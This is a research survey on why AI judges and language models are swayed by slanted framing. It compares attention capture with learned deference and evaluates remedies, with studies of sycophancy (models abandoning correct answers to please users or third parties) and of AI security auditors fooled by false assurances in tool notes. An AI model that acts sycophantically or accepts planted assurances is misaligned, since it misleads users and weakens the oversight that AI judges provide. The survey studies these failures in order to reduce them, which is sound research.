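*Good Science with Suppression* doesn't say which size of Gemma 3 produced its figures, so differences between models might explain some of the gaps. They can't explain the last row, where bigsnarfdude makes opposite general claims in two posts. One post names the softmax, which every version of the model shares, as the cause. The other says that training models to follow instructions destroyed a defence they had before. If so, the softmax is at most part of the explanation.

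The blocking results are puzzling under either explanation. If no later text could attend to the message, in any head or layer, the message could not influence it and the features should recover almost completely. Recovery of 10% or less suggests that bigsnarfdude blocked only some of the routes, that the features had dropped for another reason, or that the blocking itself did damage. The "Groot effect" post suggests that the harm had already spread through the model by the time attention finished, but the message's harm could have reached later words only through attention.

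Blocking attention to text can itself do damage. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid long stretches of neutral text from the attention of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, while keeping every word's position number. At 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), hiding the text lowered the model's accuracy at finding a fact by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. Blocking a short message leaves a much smaller gap, so it probably did less damage in Gemma, but measuring that damage would require a control that blocked a harmless message.

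Copying in clean activity has the same problem. Replacing everything in one layer with activity from a run without the slanted message would make all later layers behave as they did in that run. Recovery should then be complete, so zero recovery at 26 layers means the copying was partial or the measurement was faulty. It doesn't establish bigsnarfdude's conclusion that the effect was spread across the whole network.

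The posts are unreviewed, and neither gives margins of error for its recovery figures. They support the conclusion that Gemma's internal activity changed when it read a slanted message, as would be expected with any message that has new content. They don't establish how large the change was, whether it caused the model's choices, or whether instruction training made it worse. bigsnarfdude has published the code, so other researchers could check.

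### Distraction by rival statements

Liu gives firmer evidence that statements compete for attention. Liu asked five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to find a code, such as the secret code of "the river", in a text. The sentence containing the answer was surrounded either by neutral text or by sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of it, but fell to between 11% and 21% in long texts full of similar sentences. Contradictions caused most of the errors. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate when no sentence gave a rival code and 25% to 52% when at least one did.

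Liu also measured attention in the eight heads that normally attended most to the relevant sentence. The sentence received 51% to 77% of their attention when it stood alone, but 17% to 31% among the similar sentences. Across 126,473 trials, the sentence's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed well until the share fell to about 35%, and then its performance dropped steeply.

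This fits both the capture hypothesis and the rival explanation, because a sentence with a different code takes attention and also supplies a wrong answer. The text didn't mark either code as right, so even a perfect reader who saw two codes for the river would have to guess and would be wrong half the time. Such a reader would also divide its attention between the two codes. Among texts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, though there was little loss to explain. Liu describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal, since the study didn't alter attention.

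*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that any word in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, even a random one such as "Promotion". The probability of these random words rose 10 to 100 times, but from an extremely low starting point. In a test on capital cities, mentioning wrong answers in the prompt raised their average rank among the model's candidate words from 1,757 to 38, but the correct answer stayed first. This effect would usually decide an answer only if the model was already close to undecided.

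Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and, for capital cities, found 36 among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching these off removed most of the effect with little damage to other abilities, which is causal evidence that particular heads produce the distraction. But switching off a head removes both the attention it gives to a word and the information it brings from that word, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered. False statements also distracted the models more than true ones did, which is hard to explain by the mere presence of extra words.

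### Heads that favour the page over memory

Researchers have also studied what happens when the prompt contradicts something a model learned in training. Even unrelated text may disturb the model's recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding that, when an irrelevant passage came first, six models disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences affected the correct answer much less, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the test.

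Earlier researchers sorted attention heads into "context heads", which promote what the prompt says, and "memory heads", which promote stored knowledge. If this division were reliable, a slanted remark might work by activating the context heads, and an engineer could weaken them. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) describes a similar division in models that read images, where a small group of heads in the upper layers promotes what the picture shows and the feed-forward layers promote stored knowledge.

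*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the roles of attention heads aren't fixed. The researchers gave Gemma-2b, an older small model, either one sentence with a false capital city or a whole paragraph arguing for it. Two of the four most influential heads had opposite effects in the two cases. Switching off one of them made the false answer 13 percentage points more likely with the single sentence and 17 points less likely with the paragraph.

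Interventions that worked alone could also partly cancel out when combined. In the paragraph test, switching off the best head raised the probability of the correct answer from 3% to 12%, and switching off the best three raised it to 24%, but switching off ten raised it to only 14%. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that intervening on a single head can reliably steer a model. A persuasive paragraph resembles a slanted review more than a single false sentence does, so a head identified using simple contradictions may not be the one that causes framing effects.

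### Does attention explain the output?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention shares explain why a model gave an answer. Jain and Wallace argued that they often don't, because changing the shares frequently left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this didn't completely rule out attention as an explanation. Dangal and Shakya (2026) point out in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that the dispute mostly concerned an older type of model that sorts texts into classes.

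Dangal and Shakya examined the question in models that generate text. They raised the attention given to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16% to 24%, expecting this to help the models use earlier context. The change made no significant difference to GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

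The experiment shows that extra attention doesn't necessarily mean extra influence. It is weaker evidence about slanted remarks, because a comma carries little information that could change an answer. The researchers also confirmed the increase in attention only for words five tokens apart, so the increase may have been smaller at the longer distances where they found most of their null results.

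Dangal and Shakya's second argument is weaker. Attention to earlier words faded faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA was also worse at recalling a fact from 80 tokens back, ranking it above the distractors 58.5% of the time compared with 84% for OPT. This is what one would expect if attention mattered, though Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite of what fading attention would predict. Both models also recalled facts better at longer distances, which is harder to reconcile with the attention account, although the distance between competing facts changed too.

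*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) reports that a more targeted change, raising attention to the relevant document in heads already known to extract information from it, could reduce distraction. This result and the effect of switching off heads in Niu and colleagues' work suggest that attention is more than a by-product. It is unclear whether the same method would work for an AI judge, because often nobody can say in advance which passage deserves more weight.

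### What changes inside a biased judge

Most of this research concerns recalling facts, but two studies from 2026 looked inside models while they were judging. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined which parts of a judge contribute to its preference for an answer's position or length. Attention does contribute to some judging biases, since switching off the attention heads most involved in position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

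Attention isn't the only component involved. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced how effects passed through 41 judges and found that 82% of the effect was indirect, with more of it passing through the feed-forward layers (0.63) than through attention (0.39). The components that a common attribution method picked out as important only loosely matched those that changed the verdict (a correlation of 0.31), so a map of what a judge appears to rely on can be wrong.

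The researchers also tested whether judges that give wrong verdicts have lost the relevant information. On a set of answer pairs designed so that the better-looking answer was worse, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activity agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Much of the information was therefore still present in the judges' internal activity, which counts against the claim that overlooked evidence becomes invisible to the model. However, the judges may never have used that information, and the test involved attractive bad answers rather than slanted remarks.

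Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied cues closer to framing, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful or a label crediting the answer to GPT-2. In three open models, including Gemma 3 12B, cues that lowered a score also moved the model's internal activity in a consistent direction. Scores fell when the researchers pushed the activity in that direction without any cue, and recovered when they pushed it back with the cue present. Random pushes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

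This shows that the direction can control the score. Xu and colleagues do not claim that cues normally work through it, and they estimated it from cases where the cue had already changed the score by at least two points out of ten. The finding is also not evidence for or against capture, because a judge that took the 87% figure as a reason to mark the answer down would show the same kind of shift as one that had stopped attending to the answer.

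The best behavioural evidence against simple capture comes from *Grounded but Not Immune*, which varied the content of notes given to AI judges about an agent's work. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of the same length. Notes that made a claim had more effect the more decisively they were worded, from "might" up to "definitely". This suggests the judges were responding largely to what the notes asserted. Capture could still explain the result if decisive claims receive higher attention scores, but the study didn't measure attention.

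### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would separate the attention a remark takes from the information it supplies. Researchers could take security plans whose flaws they know and have open models judge them. They would first find remarks that change verdicts more often than either a neutral note of the same length or a repeated prompt does. They would then make two changes inside the model.

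The first change would keep the remark's share of attention but replace the information the model receives from those words with the neutral note's information. The second would leave the remark's information unchanged but restore the facts to the attention weight they had beside the neutral note. The attention weights would then add up to more than one, which is possible in an edited model but not with the ordinary softmax.

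| Change inside the model | If the remark works by starving the facts | If it works through what it says |
|---|---|---|
| Remark keeps its attention, neutral information replaces its own | Verdicts still change | Verdicts return to normal |
| Remark keeps its information, facts regain their weight | Verdicts return to normal | Verdicts still change |

If each change restored only some of the verdicts, both explanations would be partly right, and the sizes of the two recoveries would roughly show how much each contributes. The researchers would have to make the changes in every layer, because information from the remark can spread through later words. They would also need to make similar changes with prompts that contain no slanted remark, to measure how much damage the editing itself does.

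The judges should review sound plans as well as flawed ones. Drawing attention away from all the evidence should make a judge worse at telling them apart, while an alarming claim might only make it more likely to reject plans. Running the test on the same models before and after instruction training would also show which of bigsnarfdude's two accounts is right.

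## Is deference learned from human feedback the explanation?

The other common explanation for these shifts is that training has taught models to please people. If so, a judge that reads "closes most known gaps" approves the security plan because the note's writer seems to want it approved. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with the view presented at the expense of accuracy.

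### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The result is called the base model. They then give it further training, called post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example conversations, and often continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

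In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from its starting point. The usual reward model links scores to choices as follows, where r is an answer's score:

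chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user makes a mistake, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over an equally well-written correction 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a gap. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here β is how strongly the developer trains towards reward. The odds of agreement therefore grow by a factor of (0.55/0.45)^β. For a model that agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training, the formula gives:

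| How often raters prefer agreement | After weak training (β = 1) | After stronger training (β = 5) | After very strong training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |

A preference that raters show in 55 of 100 comparisons can thus become a habit that the model shows in 65 of 100 answers. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same very strong training would raise this to 7%.

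Counting the raters' choices is not always enough to predict the result. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is so fawning that raters choose it over a correction only 5% of the time, while they choose the others 55% of the time. Agreement then has a lower average score than correction (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11), so very light training makes the model agree slightly less. Stronger training eliminates the fawning answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common, so at β = 10 the model agrees 63% of the time.

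### Do raters reward agreement?

The claim that human raters favor answers that agree with the user goes back mainly to Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to Shapira and colleagues, that study found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but this is still a conjecture.

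Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others.

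These results support the proposed mechanism but limit how much it can explain. The reward models favoured the correction on most questions, so training towards their scores should make a model agree with mistaken users less often on those questions. Still, one model agreed with mistaken users more often overall after RLHF than before it. In 2025 OpenAI also blamed a decline in one of its models partly on giving too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

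### Preference training without a taste for agreement

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if nobody prefers agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training stages and data. They challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 11 kinds of objection. The model abandoned 12% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

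No person chose between the answers in these pairs. For nearly half of them, the developers simply treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 helped choose most of the others. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

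When faced with objections, however, the large Qwen model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained only on their pairs gave up 35% of its answers, and swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels cut this to 0.6%. Across 15 models that the researchers trained on different pairs, the ratio between the two source models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave up answers. DPO seems to have passed on a difference between the source models that was not visible in any single pair.

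"Learned from human feedback" is therefore too narrow a description, at least for OLMo 3. Human raters may still have played a part earlier, since Qwen3-32B must have learned the habit somewhere. DPO also does not always have this effect. It slightly lowered the rate in Tülu 3, another open model with published training stages, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models.

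### The same model before and after post-training

If post-training causes sycophancy, base models should show little of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, including four base models. They separated two quantities that a flip rate mixes together:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

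push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the answer flips to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model with a lead of 2 gives its own answer about 7.4 (e²) times the probability of the suggested one. A push of 3 flips that model's answer, but it would not flip the answer of a second model with a lead of 6. The second model looks more independent, although the suggestion moved it just as far.

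A claim placed alongside the question already swayed the base models. The base models also ranked sources in much the same order as their trained versions, such as giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten source comparisons, four datasets and five pairs of base and trained models, the order was the same before and after training in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training widened the lead of the models' preferred answers by a factor of two to twenty, so the trained models often changed their answers less.

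De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 56 open models. On identical questions, pressure towards a false answer flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the trained models'. Training helped in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions were models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The trained models changed their answers less often mainly because they favoured the right answer more strongly to begin with. Relative to that stronger preference, they were not detectably more resistant to pressure.

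### Giving way in conversation

The results were different when Yao and colleagues objected after the model had answered. When asked only "Are you sure?", base models mostly kept their answers. On the fifth of questions where their lead was largest, they almost never changed their answers, while trained models gave up between 6% and 52% of theirs. Naming a wrong alternative changed even more answers. "I think the answer is X" flipped 12% to 52% of the trained models' answers when it came with the question and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply.

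However, the base models may have been repeating themselves rather than resisting. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) notes that base models in debates tended to produce the same output turn after turn. Some base models also do give way. Llama 3.1's base version changed its answer on about half of the questions when the objection named an alternative, however large the original answer's lead. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which small base models gave up about half of their answers when simply challenged. The claim that post-training creates this behaviour is therefore well supported for some model families but is not a general rule.

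Deference is still common in current models. In *FIGS* (2026), a test with 390 conversations designed to reveal sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Of the failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, which fits the finding that a conversation makes the problem worse. But we can't tell from a finished model's failures which training stage caused them. The same limitation applies to An and colleagues, who attribute their results on hostile prompts to preference training but tested only models that had already been through it.

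### A disagreement about base models

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about claims placed alongside a question. They tested seven misleading cues on five model families. Four base models followed the cues 0.2% to 3.9% as often as their trained versions did. Llama 3.1's base version, for example, followed them 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for the trained version. The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base version followed the cues more often than its trained version did.

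The two studies share four base models, so the models are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The prompts might, because Gupta, Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a collection written for assistants. But Yao and colleagues found that putting their own prompts into a conversational format had little effect. The disagreement remains unresolved, so neither of bigsnarfdude's conflicting claims about base models is safe to rely on.

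A Qwen base model is also poor evidence of how models behave before post-training. Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-trained models to filter the training text and write some of it, so the base model may already have picked up an assistant's habits.

The timing of the change is also evidence against a simple RLHF explanation. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of known answers that flipped in OLMo-2 rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu 3 was most likely to give in to a bare challenge after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO then made it less likely to do so.

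Evidence from inside one model suggests that post-training strengthens existing mechanisms for agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that contribute to agreement, some early in the network and some late. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base and trained versions. The trained model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base model.

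### Imitating people, or trusting them sensibly

A model could learn to defer without any feedback, because people often defer to one another in the texts it imitates. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including framing, and found each bias in at least some of the models. They suggest that models pick up these biases from both human writing and human feedback. Tests on finished models can't separate the effects of these two sources.

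Neither imitation nor deference explains one framing effect, a bias towards answering "no". In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder posed moral dilemmas to models and people. Most of the models had this bias, unlike the people, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the bias probably came from fine-tuning them as chatbots. The models can't have copied the bias from people who lack it, and a tendency to say "no" isn't agreement. Post-training can therefore create framing effects unrelated to pleasing anyone. It may also explain why, in the tests with reversed questions, OpenAI's models leaned towards rejection and LLaMA models towards agreement, since a shared habit of agreeing would have pushed them all the same way.

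Deferring to someone who knows more is often reasonable, but how far a claim should move a judge depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability q and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. Its claim should multiply the odds of the option it names against any other single option by 3q/(1 − q). A source that is right 80% of the time justifies a factor of 12, or a push of about 2.5 (the natural log of 12). A source that is right 10% of the time does worse than guessing, so its claim should push the judge away from the named option by about 1.1.

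The models in Yao and colleagues' study passed part of this test. In base models, the push from a professor's claim was about 1 larger than the push from a sentence that only mentioned the option. After post-training, the difference was between 2 and 4 in three of the model families, which is about right for a source that is correct 71% to 95% of the time. By this measure, post-training arguably made the models' trust in experts more sensible.

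But a user who only said "I think the answer is X" had a similar effect on those three families. A stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" still pushed models towards the option he named, though his record should have pushed them away from it. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. A mention provides no evidence and expresses no wish for the model to satisfy, so neither trust nor deference explains that part of the effect. It looks more like the tendency Niu and colleagues found for any word in a prompt to become more likely in the answer.

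De Marez and colleagues found that a testimonial from a random person flipped 46% of answers, while a claim that most people held the false view flipped only 21%. A sensible reader should give the majority at least as much weight as one stranger, so the gap is a further sign of poor judgement about sources, unless something else in the wording explains it.

The threshold shifts in code review don't distinguish between these explanations, because a model would show them whether it had learned to please people or reasonably treated reassurance as information.

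### Does deference to a user extend to other text?

Most sycophancy research measures how a model responds to the person it is talking to. An AI judge more often encounters slanted wording in a cover note, a code comment or another agent's report, usually written by someone other than its user. Training a model only to please its user should not make it favour these authors, unless it confuses their wishes with the user's or has learned to go along with whatever it reads.

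Models yield to third parties as well as to users. In the tests by De Marez and colleagues, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers and a random person's testimonial 46%, compared with 47% for a user who claimed to be very sure. Stating that the user was a professor or a child, without suggesting an answer, flipped fewer than 1%. The endorsement of a particular answer mattered, and it didn't have to come from the user. But all of these endorsements appeared in the user's message, and a user who quotes an expert may seem to agree with the expert, so a tendency to please the user could still explain the results.

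Arguments and reassurance seem to have somewhat more influence when they come from the user. Most of the models that Kim and Khashabi tested were swayed more by a user's reply than by a side-by-side comparison, and the Claude models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested were swayed more by reassurance in the request than by reassurance from a contributor. Deference to the user would predict both results, although the two code-review tests also differed in other ways.

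Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested cues that are less connected to the user's opinion. One inserted a true but irrelevant fact that pointed to a wrong answer, and another made the model appear to have already given a wrong answer. Trained models were susceptible to these too, and OLMo-2 stuck with the planted answer about 99% of the time. When a model agrees with an answer it seems to have given, it is being consistent with itself rather than deferring to a user.

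Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the cues worked through the same internal process. For each cue, they found a direction in the model's activity that separated cases where the model gave way from cases where it resisted. In trained Llama 3.1, removing a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of the errors that cue had caused, removing another cue's direction corrected 21.9%, and removing a random direction corrected 0.8%. In Qwen 2.5, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. The process that makes a model accept a user's suggestion therefore seems to overlap partly with the one that makes it follow other misleading text. This overlap doesn't show that the model first learned to please users and then extended the habit, because it may instead have learned to rely more heavily on everything in the prompt.

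There is less evidence on tools and other agents. Yao and colleagues cite Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), who found that human experts sway language models more than other language models do. *Grounded but Not Immune* likewise found that AI judges gave more weight to a remark from a domain expert than to one from an earlier AI judge. Either ordinary trust in experts or learned deference to people could explain both results. Neither study compared the same model before and after post-training, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

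### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares the explanations, including capture of attention. Some don't make a clear prediction about larger models, and most of the tests measured answers to questions rather than judgments about someone's work.

| Explanation | Base models | Larger models | Text of unknown authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rewarded agreement | Give way much less than trained versions | Give way more, if they learn raters' tastes better | Less effect than the same claim from the user |
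| Imitation of human text | Give way before any post-training | No clear prediction | Some effect, as on human readers |
| Reasonable trust | Give way according to the source's reliability, if they learned this from text | Weigh sources more accurately | Little effect unless the text gives reasons |
| Capture of attention | Give way about as much as trained versions | No clear prediction | Same effect as a signed text that is equally striking |
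| **Tests so far** | Tested in open models, with conflicting results | Tested, with conflicting results | Partly tested, but not with documents or tool reports |

The results on model size depend on the test. Among the trained models that De Marez and colleagues studied, larger ones deferred less often, and *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* reports the same trend in longer exchanges. But Blank and colleagues found that larger models often abandoned more correct answers after an objection. Larger models are usually more confident in the right answer and may have been trained differently, so size alone is a poor test of any of these explanations.

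The closest test of text with unknown authorship comes from Yao and colleagues, who placed the sentence "The answer is X" before a question without naming a source. This moved both base and trained models further than merely mentioning the option did, which counts against the idea that models respond only to people they have been trained to please. But the trained models received the sentence inside the user's message, so they may have treated it as the user's own view. To separate the effect of the claim from that of its apparent source, researchers would have to put the same claim in the user's message, an unsigned document, a tool's report and another agent's note, and then test each version on a model before supervised fine-tuning, after it and after preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would allow such a comparison, but their preference data came largely from other models. Testing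 what a model learned from human raters would require a model trained on people's choices whose earlier versions are still available.

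## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Engineers can test a remedy without knowing why framing sways a judge. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, did this with AI judges that use notes from an analysis program to look for security flaws. The test set had 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a flawed function with its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI carried out 16,572 audits. The researchers set their main hypotheses before collecting the data to test them.

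The program listed the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array at a position that an outsider can choose, and noted which protective checks were present or missing for each. In some audits of flawed functions, Liu and Gao replaced the warnings with false assurances, such as a claim that line 12 checks a value when it doesn't. In some audits of repaired functions, they inserted false alarms about missing protection. The judge had the code and could refute either kind of false note by reading it.

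Showing deepseek-chat all the true notes hardly helped, raising its accuracy by 2 points with a margin of error of about 5 points. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the share of flaws it found from 75% to 64%. With false assurances, the share also fell by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models tested later. False alarms didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy, and deepseek-chat cleared more of the repaired functions with them (79%) than with true notes (67%).

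The models' answers suggest a reason. A warning that a check is missing leads the model to look for the check, and if the function has been repaired, the model finds it. An assurance gives the model a reason to look elsewhere. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually catch a false assurance but often didn't try. Developers who feed an analysis tool's output to a judge should therefore check the tool's guarantees at least as carefully as its warnings.

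A threshold shift alone doesn't explain this pattern, because a judge that had only become more willing to approve or reject code should follow both kinds of false note about equally. In the seven later models, false assurances raised "safe" verdicts on flawed functions by 11 points, while false alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions by 6 points. Liu and Gao recorded their prediction of an asymmetry beforehand but published the record only afterwards.

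### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to be careful. Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim for the model to verify, and deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% (p = 0.001 after correcting for the number of strategies compared). On 66 new functions, however, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four strategies on the same functions they first used to measure its success, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

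Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help either, even when the line contradicted the note. The models didn't use the contradiction unless someone asked them to check.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to disregard earlier scores and labels, also with mixed results. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points when the prompt included an earlier failing score, by 0.46 when the warning was added, and by 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. The warning worked much better on the marketing messages that the older classifier had labeled correctly, where attaching wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and not at all with it.

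The warning added about 6% to the text the model processed, and step-by-step reasoning added about 18%. These increases are small enough to make an instruction worth trying, but success on one task is poor evidence that it will work on another.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao finally chose to check the notes in a separate step before the audit. A first call compares every note with the code and quotes the lines that confirm or contradict it. The judge then receives the notes that passed this check and a separate list of those that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao developed this method on other functions, then tested it once on 300 new pairs.

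On the flawed functions with false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 5 to 19 points). Its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Showing the refuted notes seems to help more than withholding them. During development, deepseek-chat gained 13 points when they were listed and only about 6 when they were withheld.

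The remedy raised deepseek-chat's score on the test functions by 12 points, but false assurances had lowered it by only about 6, so the remedy did more than undo the deception. Some of the gain may have come from the list of contradicted assurances making the judge more suspicious. Liu and Gao attached false assurances only to flawed functions, so their test doesn't measure how often such a list would lead the judge to reject sound code.

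The method also doubles the number of calls, and it needs claims that someone can check against the work. It would not expose the slant in the security plan's two cover notes, since both are true. Replacing their vague wording with the count they leave out, 17 of 20, would be more useful.

### Asking the question both ways

An organisation can ask the judge each question in positive and negative forms, accept the verdict if the answers agree, and send the item to a person if they contradict each other. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 plans, gets 150 wrong with each form, and contradicts itself on 80. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so those 80 plans account for 40 of the 150 errors made with each form. If a person judges all 80 correctly, those 40 errors are removed, but the other 110 remain because the judge reached the same wrong verdict with both forms.

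If both forms of the question are equally accurate, asking both ways and sending contradictions to a person lowers the error rate by at most half the flip rate. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of items in tests by Hwang and colleagues, so this remedy would remove at most about 2.9 percentage points of error. It would also double the number of calls and send 58 of every 1,000 items to a person. With LLaMA 3.2 1B, about two-thirds of items would go to a person, leaving little reason to use the judge.

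Some contradictions arise by chance or because the AI judge misreads a negated question. Using a favourable and an unfavourable cover note instead of negating the question would avoid the misreading. The person who settles the contradiction should see both notes or neither, since one slanted note could sway them too. When the question contains a contested term, such as whether an applicant is "qualified", neither answer is necessarily wrong. The benefit then is that a person chooses the answer, which would otherwise depend on the wording.

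### Hiding authors, labels and earlier scores

Removing a remark from a judge's input prevents the judge from responding to it. In code review, hiding descriptions and comments restored most of the detections that tailored descriptions had suppressed. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt, but it is hard to know what is irrelevant.

Removing every assurance from the analysis notes did not protect deepseek-chat from the false ones, probably because these had replaced true warnings and deleting them didn't bring the warnings back. When the notes were true, removing the assurances lowered the model's detection by 10 points.

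The same trade-off applies to the marketing messages. Without seeing the older classifier's labels, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the 219 the classifier got right. With the labels visible, it got only 25 of the 222 mislabeled messages right, down from 48 without them. Showing the labels would still produce more correct verdicts overall if GPT-4.1 got at least 191 (87%) of the other 219 messages right. The experiment used only wrong labels, so its results can't show whether hiding labels is better for this mix of right and wrong ones.

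A compromise is to hide the context at first. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat audit each function without notes, then reconsider with them. In the development tests, this was the only strategy in which true notes measurably improved accuracy, by 5 points, but it did little against false assurances.

### Adding the opposite framing

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) counters one framing with its opposite instead of a neutral version. The model first answers the question, then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. It then uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering them fairly, and revises its first answer to follow that guideline. This takes four calls per question.

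The tests concerned social stereotypes, not the quality of someone's work. In one set, the model reads a short scenario that mentions people from two groups, then has to pick which of them has some good or bad trait. The scenario doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is always correct. The method reduced the gap in bias between the two framings by 92%, averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

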